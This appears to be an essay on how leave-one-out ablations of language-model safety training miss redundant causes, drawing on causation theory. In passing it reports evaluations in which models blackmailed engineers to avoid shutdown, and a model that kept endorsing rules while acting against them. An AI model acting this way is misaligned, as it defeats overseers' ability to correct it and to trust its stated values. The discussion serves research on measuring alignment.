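# Why removing one ingredient at a time understates redundant causes of alignment success

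## What an ablation measures and what goes into RLHF

In machine learning, an ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure how the result changes. The computer scientist Allen Newell named the method in 1975 by analogy with studies in biology, as *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) recounts. Ablations have since become routine. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) found that nearly half of the papers submitted between 2023 and 2025 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had at least one review that mentioned ablations.

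To find out why a language model behaves well, researchers drop one ingredient from its training recipe, train again and compare the two models. The recipe is usually some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Strictly, RLHF is one stage of training among several, but the term can also cover everything from the pretraining data onward. This wider sense is more useful for asking where good behaviour came from.

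Suppose a developer trains a model with two safety ingredients. The first is a set of example conversations in which an assistant declines to do harm, and the second is a later round of training on human preferences that rewards the same conduct. The finished model picks a harmful action in 5% of test cases. The rate is still 5% when the developer retrains without the conversations, and also when the developer restores them and leaves out the preference round. Neither ingredient seems to matter, so the developer drops both to save money, and the rate rises to 40%.

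The measurements were correct, but it was a mistake to conclude from them that each ingredient contributed nothing. Either ingredient was enough alone, so removing one left the other to produce the same behaviour. Such ingredients are redundant causes, meaning that one can wholly or partly substitute for another. Real recipes rarely have ingredients that are each fully sufficient, though *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) comes fairly close. Its model answered safely 43.9% of the time before safety training, 90.2% after only the first of two stages and 81.6% after only the second.

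### The ingredients, in the order they act

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across hundreds of billions of tokens or more, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" names George W. Bush and then goes on to executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

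Pretraining may affect alignment because web text contains a great deal about how AI systems behave, from science fiction to safety research. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied this ingredient in *Alignment Pretraining*. They filtered it out of one model's training data, and for other models they added synthetic documents about AIs acting well or badly, at about 1% of the training tokens.

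The next stage is midtraining, a term with no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the later stages, typically with more specialised data mixed into general text. Some developers now include alignment material in this stage. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form as ordinary documents, without user or assistant turns, about the facts, rules or motives that should shape the model's later behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used documents discussing a Model Spec, a developer's written account of how its model should behave. Two models trained this way could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning, depending on the Spec. An ingredient can therefore act mainly by changing what the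 model learns from a later one.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the base model into an assistant. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on conversations, and developers usually compute the loss only on the assistant's replies. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the pattern for RLHF, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from late 2024, used about a million. Safety data normally make up a small share of the SFT data.

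The next step is training on preferences, and there are two main methods. In the older one, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

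Developers who train a reward model then use it for reinforcement learning (RL). The language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Since 2024, many recipes have added a second kind of RL, in which a program checks the answers, for tasks such as mathematics and coding. The largest recipes of 2026 are even longer. Some developers train ten or more specialist models and then distil them into one, which gives an experimenter many more ingredients to remove.

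### The KL penalty and the system prompt

A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. If the developer optimizes against it for long enough, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving too far from the model that entered the RL stage, and Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include one. The objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

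Here $\pi$ is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers. The prompt $x$ comes from a set $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is the model's answer. The reward model, with its own parameters $\theta$, gives that answer the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, first over the model's answers to a prompt and then over prompts.

The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers that the current model writes. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows large when the current model favours answers that the reference model would almost never produce. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty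 relative to the reward. To ablate this ingredient, a researcher sets $\beta$ to zero and reruns the RL stage.

The last ingredient, the system prompt, involves no training. It is a block of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. Removing it takes only a moment, but it can account for much of what users see. In 2023, people complained that chat models with "too much RLHF" refused harmless requests, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer. Lambert argues that those refusals also reflected deployment settings, including the system prompt.

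Some ingredients in this recipe might overlap. Tice and colleagues, following a standard open recipe, put 150,000 safety examples into SFT and another 26,000 into DPO, all drawn from the same three datasets, so removing the safety examples from one stage leaves closely related ones in the other. The KL penalty may also overlap with an effect of RL itself. Work that Lambert reviews suggests that RL on a model's own answers tends to settle on solutions near the starting point even without an explicit penalty. If so, setting $\beta$ to zero removes only one of two restraints. These examples don't prove redundancy, but they make it a real possibility in ordinary recipes.

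### Two kinds of ablation

"Ablation" covers two different experiments, and it is easy to carry a conclusion from one to the other by accident.

In a recipe ablation, the researcher removes an ingredient and trains the model again, keeping the other ingredients and the training settings fixed. The network's weights still change, because every later stage starts from a different model, which may learn different things from that stage. The result shows how a model would behave if it had never had the ingredient.

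A component ablation measures how far a finished network relies on one of its parts, such as a single neuron. The researcher switches off that part without retraining the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the two common ways to do this: setting the part's output to zero, or replacing it with its average over a body of training data. The rest of the network stays unchanged. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) includes this condition in its definition because the purpose is to interpret that particular model.

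A component ablation can identify an important part of a model without showing which training ingredients produced it. In the opening example, suppose that refusals in the finished model all pass through one small group of neurons. Switching the group off would ruin the model's behaviour, so a component ablation would correctly identify it as important. But the developer still wouldn't know whether the conversations or the preference round had built it, or whether either could have built it alone. A recipe ablation is the relevant experiment for finding out which ingredients made a model well behaved.

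Even there, removing a dataset doesn't keep everything else fixed, because it also shrinks the total amount of data and raises the share of whatever remains. When *AgentAlign* (2025) removed ordinary third-party data from a safety-training mixture, the model refused somewhat more often, including on harmless requests, and the paper attributes this to the smaller share of benign examples. Researchers can guard against this problem by replacing the removed data. Tice and colleagues repeated documents they had kept, so that the filtered model saw as many tokens as the unfiltered one. Baines and colleagues gave their control models an equal quantity of unrelated text.

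Many ablations modify a component instead of removing it. In the papers that Abramovich and Chechik examined, 59% of the ablations were modifications and 41% were removals. A modification measures the difference between two versions of a component. If the new version can do most of what the original did, that difference will be small even if the component's function is important.

### What counts as alignment success

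An ablation needs a metric to compare, and alignment has several. A refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. It should be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, so careful studies report both rates. A preference win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which judges, either people or another model, prefer one model's answer to the other's. It reflects helpfulness, style and anything else the judges notice.

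A misalignment rate is the share of test cases in which a model chooses the misaligned action. Tice and colleagues computed theirs from 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. They averaged over eight wordings and orderings of each question, because small changes of format can shift a model's choice. A model choosing at random would score 50%. More elaborate tests place the model in a longer fictional situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier tests of this kind in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

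An ablation result depends on which of these measures is used, and removing an ingredient can have no visible effect on one measure and a large effect on another. When *Tulu 3* (2024) removed the safety data, the safety average changed but most other scores stayed about the same. A reader who looked only at the mathematics and coding scores would have concluded that the safety data was useless.

The mismatch between what training targets and what an ablation measures can also be subtle. The safety examples that Tice and colleagues used after pretraining mostly concern misuse, such as toxic text and dangerous know-how, while their scenarios test for deception and power-seeking. Those examples may do a great deal to prevent misuse even if they barely change the misalignment rate. Baines and colleagues trained a model to follow a charter of rules when assigning trading ships, then changed 2%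 of its fine-tuning examples to favour profit. Its rate of rule-following choices fell from 90% to 13%, yet in conversation it endorsed the rules about as often as before. An ablation scored on conversation alone would have missed the change.

### The ablation table and how people read it

Results usually appear in a table with one row for the full recipe and one for each removal. The table below extends the opening example with two more ingredients. The figures are invented.

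| Recipe | Misalignment rate | Change from full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 5% | – |
| Without midtraining documents about well-behaved AI | 6% | +1 point |
| Without safety conversations in SFT | 5% | 0 |
| Without the preference round | 5% | 0 |
| Without the KL penalty | 7% | +2 points |

Each figure in the last column is a leave-one-out effect, the change in the outcome after removing one ingredient from the full recipe. Most readers will take the column as a ranking in which the KL penalty matters most, the midtraining documents matter a little, and the other two ingredients contribute nothing.

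This reading is close to the standard one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a methods guide for engineers and computer scientists, states that the gap between the full system and the system without a component measures that component's contribution. *AblateCell* (2026), which describes a software agent that automatically runs ablations on biological models, uses the same idea to classify a component as critical if removing it changes the score by at least 5% of the full system's score. In the table, that threshold is a quarter of a point. The midtraining documents and the KL penalty would therefore count as critical, but the two ingredients that raise the misalignment rate to 40% when removed together would not.

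The guide also warns that a clean ablation does not show that components are independent, and that tests of one factor at a time cannot detect interactions. Some papers apply this warning to their own results. *SRAG* (2026), on a document-retrieval system, reports a large gain from the whole system but no significant effect from any single removal, and cautions against concluding that the parts are unimportant. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) found that four removal effects added up to less than a third of the full improvement, although some of those small differences could be noise because each configuration was run only once.

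The invented table, like many real ones, lacks the row that would settle the matter, in which both safety ingredients are removed. The computing required is a large part of the reason. With four ingredients, a table like this one takes five training runs, and testing every combination takes sixteen. Tice and colleagues put a single pretraining run, for a model far smaller than the leading ones, at about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip.

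## The arithmetic of removing one of several overlapping causes

To calculate how much a single removal can miss, let $N$ be the full set of ingredients under study and $S$ any subset of it. A developer trains a model with the ingredients in $S$ and tests it. The model's score $v(S)$ is the share of test cases without a failure, so a model that fails 5% of the time scores 95%. The recipe with none of the ingredients scores $v(\varnothing)$ and still contains everything the experiment holds fixed, such as the ordinary pretraining text.

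Each ingredient $i$ has a leave-one-out effect $L_i$ and an add-one-in effect $A_i$:

$$L_i = v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}),\qquad A_i = v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)$$

The leave-one-out effect is the figure in an ordinary ablation table. The developer measures the add-one-in effect by starting with none of the ingredients and adding just one. (*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* uses the term for adding components one after another, so each component's figure can depend on the order.) If every ingredient contributed a fixed amount regardless of the others, the two effects would be equal.

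### Ingredients that fail independently

Suppose a model with no safety ingredients fails in every test case, and two ingredients each stop 90% of failures, independently. Adding either ingredient alone cuts failures from 100% to 10%, so each add-one-in effect is 90 points. With both ingredients, the model fails in 1% of cases. Removing either one raises failures only to 10%, so each leave-one-out effect is 9 points. The two leave-one-out effects add up to 18 points, although the ingredients together reduce failures by 99 points.

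The other 81 points come from cases in which both ingredients work (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%), where removing just one changes nothing. Removing an ingredient causes new failures only in the 9% of cases in which it works and the other doesn't.

With more ingredients of the same strength, the leave-one-out effect shrinks tenfold each time:

| Ingredients in the recipe | Failures with all of them | Add-one-in effect of each | Leave-one-out effect of each | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Total gain |
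|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90 points | 90 points | 90 points | 90 points |
| 2 | 1% | 90 points | 9 points | 18 points | 99 points |
| 3 | 0.1% | 90 points | 0.9 points | 2.7 points | 99.9 points |
| 4 | 0.01% | 90 points | 0.09 points | 0.36 points | 99.99 points |

These figures are differences in percentage points; as a ratio, each removal in the last three rows multiplies failures by ten.

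For ingredients of any strength, let $q_i$ be the share of failures that ingredient $i$ lets through. Then

$$v(S)=1-\prod_{i\in S}q_i,\qquad A_i=1-q_i,\qquad L_i=(1-q_i)\prod_{j\neq i}q_j$$

The product in the last formula is the failure rate of the recipe without ingredient $i$. An ingredient's leave-one-out effect is thus its add-one-in effect multiplied by the failure rate of everything else, so it looks small when the other ingredients work well. In this model, a stronger ingredient always has a larger leave-one-out effect, but the ratios between ingredients' effects change. If one ingredient stops 90% of failures and another stops 50%, their add-one-in effects are 90 and 50 points, but their leave-one-out effects are 45 and 5.

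Developers often create this situation on purpose. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can fail without causing harm. In their example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail at once in one case in ten billion. Removing one technique would raise that to one in a billion, a difference too small for any ordinary safety test to detect.

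Dung and Mai doubt that real alignment techniques fail independently. Suppose the two ingredients in the first example always fail in the same cases. The failure rate is then 10% with either or both, so each leave-one-out effect drops to zero, while the add-one-in effects stay at 90 points. If they never fail in the same case, using both eliminates failures, and removing either raises the failure rate by 10 points. The example therefore doesn't depend on independence, because whatever the correlation, removing one ingredient raises the failure rate by at most 10 points, since the other keeps it down to 10% by itself.

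A real recipe for mathematical reasoning shows a similar gap. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested changes to an RL recipe first by adding them to a baseline and later by removing them from the finished recipe. Adding higher numerical precision in the model's final layer to the baseline raised the estimated ceiling on the model's pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing it from the finished recipe made little difference to the ceiling, as did most of the other single removals. The gain from adding it was much larger than the ceiling's error margin of 0.02, which came from three repeat runs.

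The comparison isn't exact, because the additions generally used shorter runs than the removals. The gap probably arose because the finished recipe had a different loss function. Khatri and colleagues found that higher precision helps most with older loss functions, which are more prone to numerical instability.

### When any few of the ingredients are enough

Redundancy is more extreme when the outcome depends on a threshold. Suppose a model behaves well if its recipe has at least $k$ of $n$ ingredients, no matter which, and badly otherwise. If $n$ is greater than $k$, removing any one ingredient from the full recipe leaves at least $k$, so every leave-one-out effect is zero.

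Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, proved a result of this kind for individual training examples. In their model, the data fall into groups of interchangeable examples, and the learner needs one example from each group. If every group has at least two examples, the leave-one-out value of every example is zero, even though deleting a whole group hurts the learner's performance. They conclude that an example's value depends on which other examples are present. Real examples are rarely perfect substitutes, and in their experiments the pattern faded gradually as the groups became less uniform.

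With $k=1$, add-one-in tests would reveal the redundancy, since any ingredient produces the full gain alone. When $k$ is 2 or more, these tests fail too. If any two of three ingredients suffice, adding one to the empty recipe does nothing, and neither does removing one from the full recipe. A developer who ran all six comparisons would find no effect, even though the ingredients together produce the entire result. Only removing two together would show the loss.

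The zeros also depend on all three ingredients being present. If the developer drops one as useless and repeats the ablation, the recipe has exactly the two ingredients it needs, so each now has a leave-one-out effect equal to the whole gain.

Language models probably don't have thresholds this sharp, but softer ones are plausible. Many tests record only which action a model chooses. If training makes the safe action much more likely than the harmful one, weakening that training somewhat may not change the choice.

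### Diminishing returns

Single removals understate the total whenever an ingredient adds less to a fuller recipe than to an emptier one. Formally, for any recipe $S$ contained in a larger recipe $T$, and any ingredient $i$ outside $T$,

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\;\geq\;v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)$$

Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) gives the example of coffee and tea. Both wake a person up, so someone who already has one gains less from the other. The independent-failures formula is also submodular, because it is an instance of what Bilmes calls probabilistic coverage.

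It follows at once that $L_i\leq A_i$: let $S$ be the empty recipe and $T$ the full recipe without ingredient $i$. The result for the sum takes one more step. Number the ingredients from 1 to $n$ and add them to the empty recipe in that order. The gains along the way add up to the total gain:

$$v(N)-v(\varnothing)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[v(\{1,\dots,i\})-v(\{1,\dots,i-1\})\big]$$

When ingredient $i$ goes in, the recipe holds only the ingredients before it, which are some or all of the others in $N$. By diminishing returns, the gain at that step is at least as large as the gain from adding $i$ last, which is $L_i$. It is also no larger than the gain from adding $i$ first, which is $A_i$. Summing over all the steps gives

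$$\sum_i L_i\;\leq\;v(N)-v(\varnothing)\;\leq\;\sum_i A_i$$

In the two-ingredient example, these three quantities are 18, 99 and 180 points. Removals understate the total and additions overstate it, so a developer who has measured both knows that the total must lie between them.

The same argument applies to removing only some of a recipe's ingredients. Under diminishing returns, removing a group of ingredients together has an effect at least as large as the sum of their separate leave-one-out effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found such a gap in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, which the intact model favoured by a margin of 2.57. Switching off eleven attention heads, units that move information between words, one at a time gave reductions in the margin that summed to 0.67, while switching off all eleven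 at once reduced it by 1.30.

Total curvature measures how severe the masking can get. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) defines it as the largest proportional drop from an element's value alone to the value it adds to the others. For a training recipe with diminishing returns, that is the largest value of $1-L_i/A_i$ among the ingredients that have some effect alone. It is 0 when contributions add up, 0.9 in the two-ingredient example and 0.99 with three such ingredients. It reaches 1 when an ingredient that is useful alone adds nothing to the rest.

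A training recipe doesn't necessarily have diminishing returns, but they are likely when single ingredients work well and the score has a maximum. In *Think-Reflect-Revise*, the two safety-training stages raised the rate of safe answers by 46.3 and 37.7 points when used alone. These gains add up to 84 points, but the model's starting rate left room for only 56.1, so at least 27.9 points must overlap. The first stage alone left only 9.8% of answers unsafe, so removing the second stage from the full recipe could lower the rate by at most 9.8 points.

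Diminishing returns are sufficient for understatement but not necessary. In the example where any two of three ingredients are enough, the second ingredient adds more than the first, so returns do not always diminish. The leave-one-out effects still sum to zero.

### Ingredients that need each other

Removing one ingredient at a time overstates the total effect when the ingredients are complements, such as a reward model and the RL stage that uses it. Suppose that together they cut failures from 40% to 5%. Without the reward model, the RL stage has nothing to optimize, and without the RL stage, the reward model is unused. Removing either one loses the full 35-point gain, so the leave-one-out effects sum to 70 points. Each add-one-in effect is zero. In general, both inequalities above reverse if each ingredient always adds more when more of the others are present.

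*UniSD* (2026) describes a recipe for self-distillation, in which a language model learns from its own outputs. A model trained with the full recipe scored 85.0% on a set of science questions, 3.5 points above the original model. Removing the recipe's five components one at a time lowered the score by 3.5, 2.5, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.2 points, a total of 8.6. The losses sum to more than the improvement, possibly because the components complement each other. But the original model is an imperfect baseline, because it had no self-distillation at all. If self-distillation without the five components makes the model worse, the components together add more than 3.5 points, and the excess is smaller or absent.

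Real recipes can mix both patterns, and the errors can then cancel. A recipe might have two interchangeable safety datasets and a fine-tuning stage without which neither has any effect. Removing either dataset alone changes nothing, while removing the fine-tuning stage eliminates the whole gain. The leave-one-out effects therefore sum to exactly the total gain, as they would if each ingredient contributed a fixed amount regardless of the others. A developer who took this match as a sign that the ablation was complete would attribute the whole gain to the fine-tuning stage. Bilmes's breakfast example has the same mixture, since lemon and milk each go well with tea but not with each other.

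### How noise turns a small effect into none

Two models trained on the same recipe differ by chance, because the random seed sets things like the order of the training data. A masked effect can easily be smaller than this variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models five times, changing only the seed, and measured how often each model complied with 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. This 9-point gap is as large as the leave-one-out effect in the two-ingredient example. With three ingredients, the effect would be 0.9 points, or about four of the 440 requests.

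Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, had a similar experience when they trained models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks interpreting differences between training corpora before they reran one configuration with new seeds. Three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider spread than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They give a standard formula for the number of runs $m$ that each recipe needs for a 90% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level:

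$$m\;\gtrsim\;2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2}$$

Here $\sigma$, estimated at 4.4 points, is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed. With that much noise, one run per recipe would be enough to detect an add-one-in effect of 90 points. A leave-one-out effect of 9 points would take about five runs per recipe, and one of 0.9 points about 500. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so every tenfold reduction from masking multiplies it by a hundred.

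The figure of 500 is illustrative, because three runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$ and failure rates near zero usually vary less than mid-range accuracies. Some measures also vary much less between runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had benchmark averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. At that level of noise, two runs per recipe could detect a difference of 0.9 points. Even in that paper, the measured effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed.

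Most ablation tables have one run per row, so a masked effect tends to be reported as "no significant difference", which readers then take to mean no effect. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* warns against this inference and recommends an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference would be negligible, then checks that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. This accounts for noise but not for masking, because the test could establish that removing one ingredient changes almost nothing even if that ingredient is one of two that can each produce the entire result alone.

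Noise is less of a problem for joint removals when the overlap is large. In the two-ingredient example, removing both lowers the score by 99 points, which a single run would reveal. Small interactions are harder to detect because measuring one requires four recipes (both ingredients, each alone, and neither), each with its own noise. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), which proposes a way to pay contributors to open research challenges, estimated that detecting an interaction equal to 1% of the baseline score would take 132 runs for each pair.

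### Dropping an ingredient and explaining a result

A developer could fairly object that the small number is correct. The leave-one-out effect is the right quantity for deciding whether to drop one ingredient while keeping all the others. In the two-ingredient example, dropping one raises the failure rate by only 9 points. If the ingredient is expensive and a failure rate of 10% is acceptable, the developer should drop it, regardless of the 90 points it would have gained alone.

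The developer will underestimate the increase in failures if they use the same table to drop several ingredients. With three ingredients that each stop 90% of failures, removing any one raises the failure rate by 0.9 percentage points. Adding two of those increases predicts that dropping two ingredients would raise the rate from 0.1% to 1.9%, but the true rate would be 10%. A cautious developer can avoid this error by dropping one ingredient at a time and repeating the ablation after each step. They would then see the increase from the next removal grow from 0.9 points to 9, and finally to 90, early enough to stop. But that takes new training runs at every step, and a published table usually reports only the first round.

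A researcher who explains the good behaviour by crediting each of the two ingredients with its leave-one-out effect accounts for only 18 of the 99 points, although nothing else in the recipe produced the other 81. *Data Shapley* (2019) rejects the leave-one-out effect as a fair measure of what each piece of training data contributes. It proposes the Shapley value, which averages what an ingredient adds over every order in which the ingredients could be added. Another developer might copy only the ingredients that looked important, and if each redundant ingredient showed a negligible effect, the new recipe will contain none of them.

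Even the decision to drop a single ingredient depends on the rest of the recipe staying the same. Khatri and colleagues considered returning the seemingly redundant changes to their default settings but decided against it. Removing the higher-precision computation had made little difference to the smaller model, but it hurt performance in a run on a larger model of a different design.

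## Overdetermination and preemption in theories of causation

Under the but-for test, the usual legal test of causation, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. A leave-one-out ablation applies the same test to a training recipe. The test fails when a backup would have produced the same result, which legal scholars have known since at least 1925, as Hitchcock notes in *Pearl on Actual Causation* (2021). Several of the fixes proposed by legal scholars and philosophers suggest a further comparison that can reveal a cause the but-for test misses.

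### Lewis's analysis and three hard cases

The philosopher David Lewis proposed the best-known modern version of the test in 1973. In his terms, an event $e$ causally depends on an event $c$ if both happened and $e$ would not have happened without $c$. To work out what would have happened, one keeps the past as it was until about the time of $c$, makes a small change that prevents $c$, and follows the consequences forward. Lewis ruled out "backtracking", which means inferring that if $c$ had not happened, its earlier causes would have been different. In a recipe ablation, the researcher likewise leaves the earlier stages alone, removes the ingredient and lets the later stages run.

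Most of the standard counterexamples involve two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle and never miss. Structural equations make these cases easy to check. Let $ST$ be 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she doesn't, let $BT$ be the same for Billy, and let $BS$ be 1 if the bottle shatters and 0 if it doesn't. The symbols $\land$, $\lor$ and $\lnot$ mean "and", "or" and "not". Each equation determines the value of the variable on its left from those on its right. To find out what would have happened without Suzy's throw, we set $ST$ to 0 and recalculate everything that depends on it.

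In symmetric overdetermination, both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, and either would have broken it:

$$BS=ST\lor BT$$

Suzy and Billy both throw, so $ST=BT=1$. If $ST$ becomes 0, $BT$ is still 1 and the bottle still shatters. The bottle also shatters if $BT$ becomes 0 and $ST$ stays 1. By the but-for test, neither throw caused the bottle to shatter, although nothing else touched it.

In early preemption, Billy lets Suzy go first and would throw only if she didn't:

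$$BT=\lnot ST,\qquad BS=ST\lor BT$$

Suzy throws her rock, Billy doesn't throw his, and the bottle shatters. Setting $ST$ to 0 changes $BT$ to 1, so Billy throws and the bottle still shatters. Suzy's throw fails the test even though she was the only one who threw.

In late preemption, both children throw, but Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's sails through the space where the bottle stood. The equations need two more variables, $SH$ and $BH$, for whether each child's rock hits:

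$$SH=ST,\qquad BH=BT\land\lnot SH,\qquad BS=SH\lor BH$$

Here $SH=1$ and $BH=0$. Without Suzy's throw, $SH$ becomes 0, $BH$ becomes 1, and the bottle shatters a moment later. This case differs from early preemption in timing, because Billy's rock was still on its way when the bottle broke, whereas in the early case he had already given up his throw.

### Chains and sufficient sets

Lewis's own repair, in his 1973 account, was to say that $c$ causes $e$ if a chain of events links them and each event depends on the one before it. In early preemption, the middle link can be Suzy's rock in mid-air. The rock would not have been there without her throw. If it had vanished in flight, the bottle would have survived, because Billy had already decided not to throw. This reasoning requires the ban on backtracking. Without it, one could argue that if the rock had been missing, Suzy would not have thrown,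 and Billy therefore would have. No such chain leads from Billy to the broken bottle, so the account correctly identifies Suzy's throw as the cause.

Chains of dependence don't help with late preemption. If Suzy's rock vanished in flight, Billy's, right behind it, would still break the bottle. They don't help with simultaneous hits either, which Lewis set aside because he thought they prompted no clear judgement. Chains also make too many things count as causes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and so is able to walk on. Each step depends on the one before, so the boulder counts as a cause of the hiker's walking on, an odd result that Lewis accepted.

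In 2000 Lewis proposed a test that varies the cause slightly instead of deleting it. If Suzy throws a lighter rock or throws a little sooner, the bottle breaks differently, while similar changes to Billy's throw make no difference. Lewis called this relation influence. The test also handles a case in which a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment and the soldiers, who obey the higher rank, advance. Only a different order from the major would have changed what they did. The weak point is deciding how much variation to allow, because Billy could also have changed the outcome by throwing much earlier.

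J. L. Mackie's 1965 account of causation started from sufficient conditions. A short circuit can't burn down a house by itself, but it can if there is flammable material nearby and no sprinkler. That combination is enough for a fire, though other combinations would be too. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

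Each rock throw fits this description because it is part of a sufficient combination that also includes an intact bottle in the rock's path. But Mackie's full account also required that no other sufficient combination be present at the time. When two rocks arrive together, both combinations are present, so neither throw qualifies alone. Mackie therefore treated the pair as the cause.

The legal scholar Richard Wright dropped that requirement. Under his NESS test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Suzy's throw is necessary to one such set and Billy's to another, so both are causes when the rocks land together. In late preemption, Billy's throw is not a cause, because his set would have to include a bottle still standing when his rock arrived, and the bottle was already broken.

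The NESS test can deny credit to a large contribution when another is sufficient alone. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose of poison and Jane gives him half a dose. Any sufficient set has to include Julie's dose, which is enough by itself, so Jane's is never necessary. The same is true if Jane gives 99% of a lethal dose. A training recipe could easily have one ingredient that is strong enough alone and another that falls just short, and the test would give the weaker ingredient no credit.

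### Dependence under a contingency

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but applied it under different circumstances. An event can be a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some contingency, such as the other child not throwing. Deciding which contingencies to allow is difficult, because a loose rule would count Billy's throw as a cause even when his rock misses.

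Their 2001 definition has three conditions. For $X=x$ to be a cause of an outcome:

1. $X$ really had the value $x$, and the outcome really occurred.
2. The variables divide into a set $Z$, which contains $X$ and the path from it to the outcome, and a set $W$ off to the side. There is some setting $w$ of the side variables for which
   - (a) changing $X$ prevents the outcome, and
   - (b) leaving $X$ at $x$ preserves the outcome, even if one resets any of the variables in $Z$ to the values they actually had.
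3. $X=x$ contains nothing superfluous. (Without this condition, Suzy's throwing and sneezing would be a cause.)

For the simultaneous rocks, we can take Billy's throw as the side variable and set $BT$ to 0. If Suzy doesn't throw, then $BS=0\lor 0=0$, which satisfies (a). If she does, then $BS=1\lor 0=1$, which satisfies (b). Suzy's throw is therefore a cause, and by symmetry Billy's is too.

Late preemption needs the longer set of equations. Suzy's throw again counts as a cause under the contingency $BT=0$. The corresponding test for Billy sets $ST$ to 0. The bottle then survives without his throw, as (a) requires, and shatters with it because his rock hits. But (b) also requires the bottle to shatter when $BH$ is set back to its actual value of 0, since Billy's rock never hit the bottle. In that case neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so the contingency fails (b) and cannot make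 Billy's throw a cause. No other division of the variables makes it a cause either.

The NESS test is close to Halpern and Pearl's definition. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that a version of the test gives the same answers as the definition under conditions that hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's examples. The 2001 version of the definition failed on a counterexample in which A loads a gun for B, who never fires it, while C shoots the prisoner dead. It counted A as a cause of the death, so Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005.

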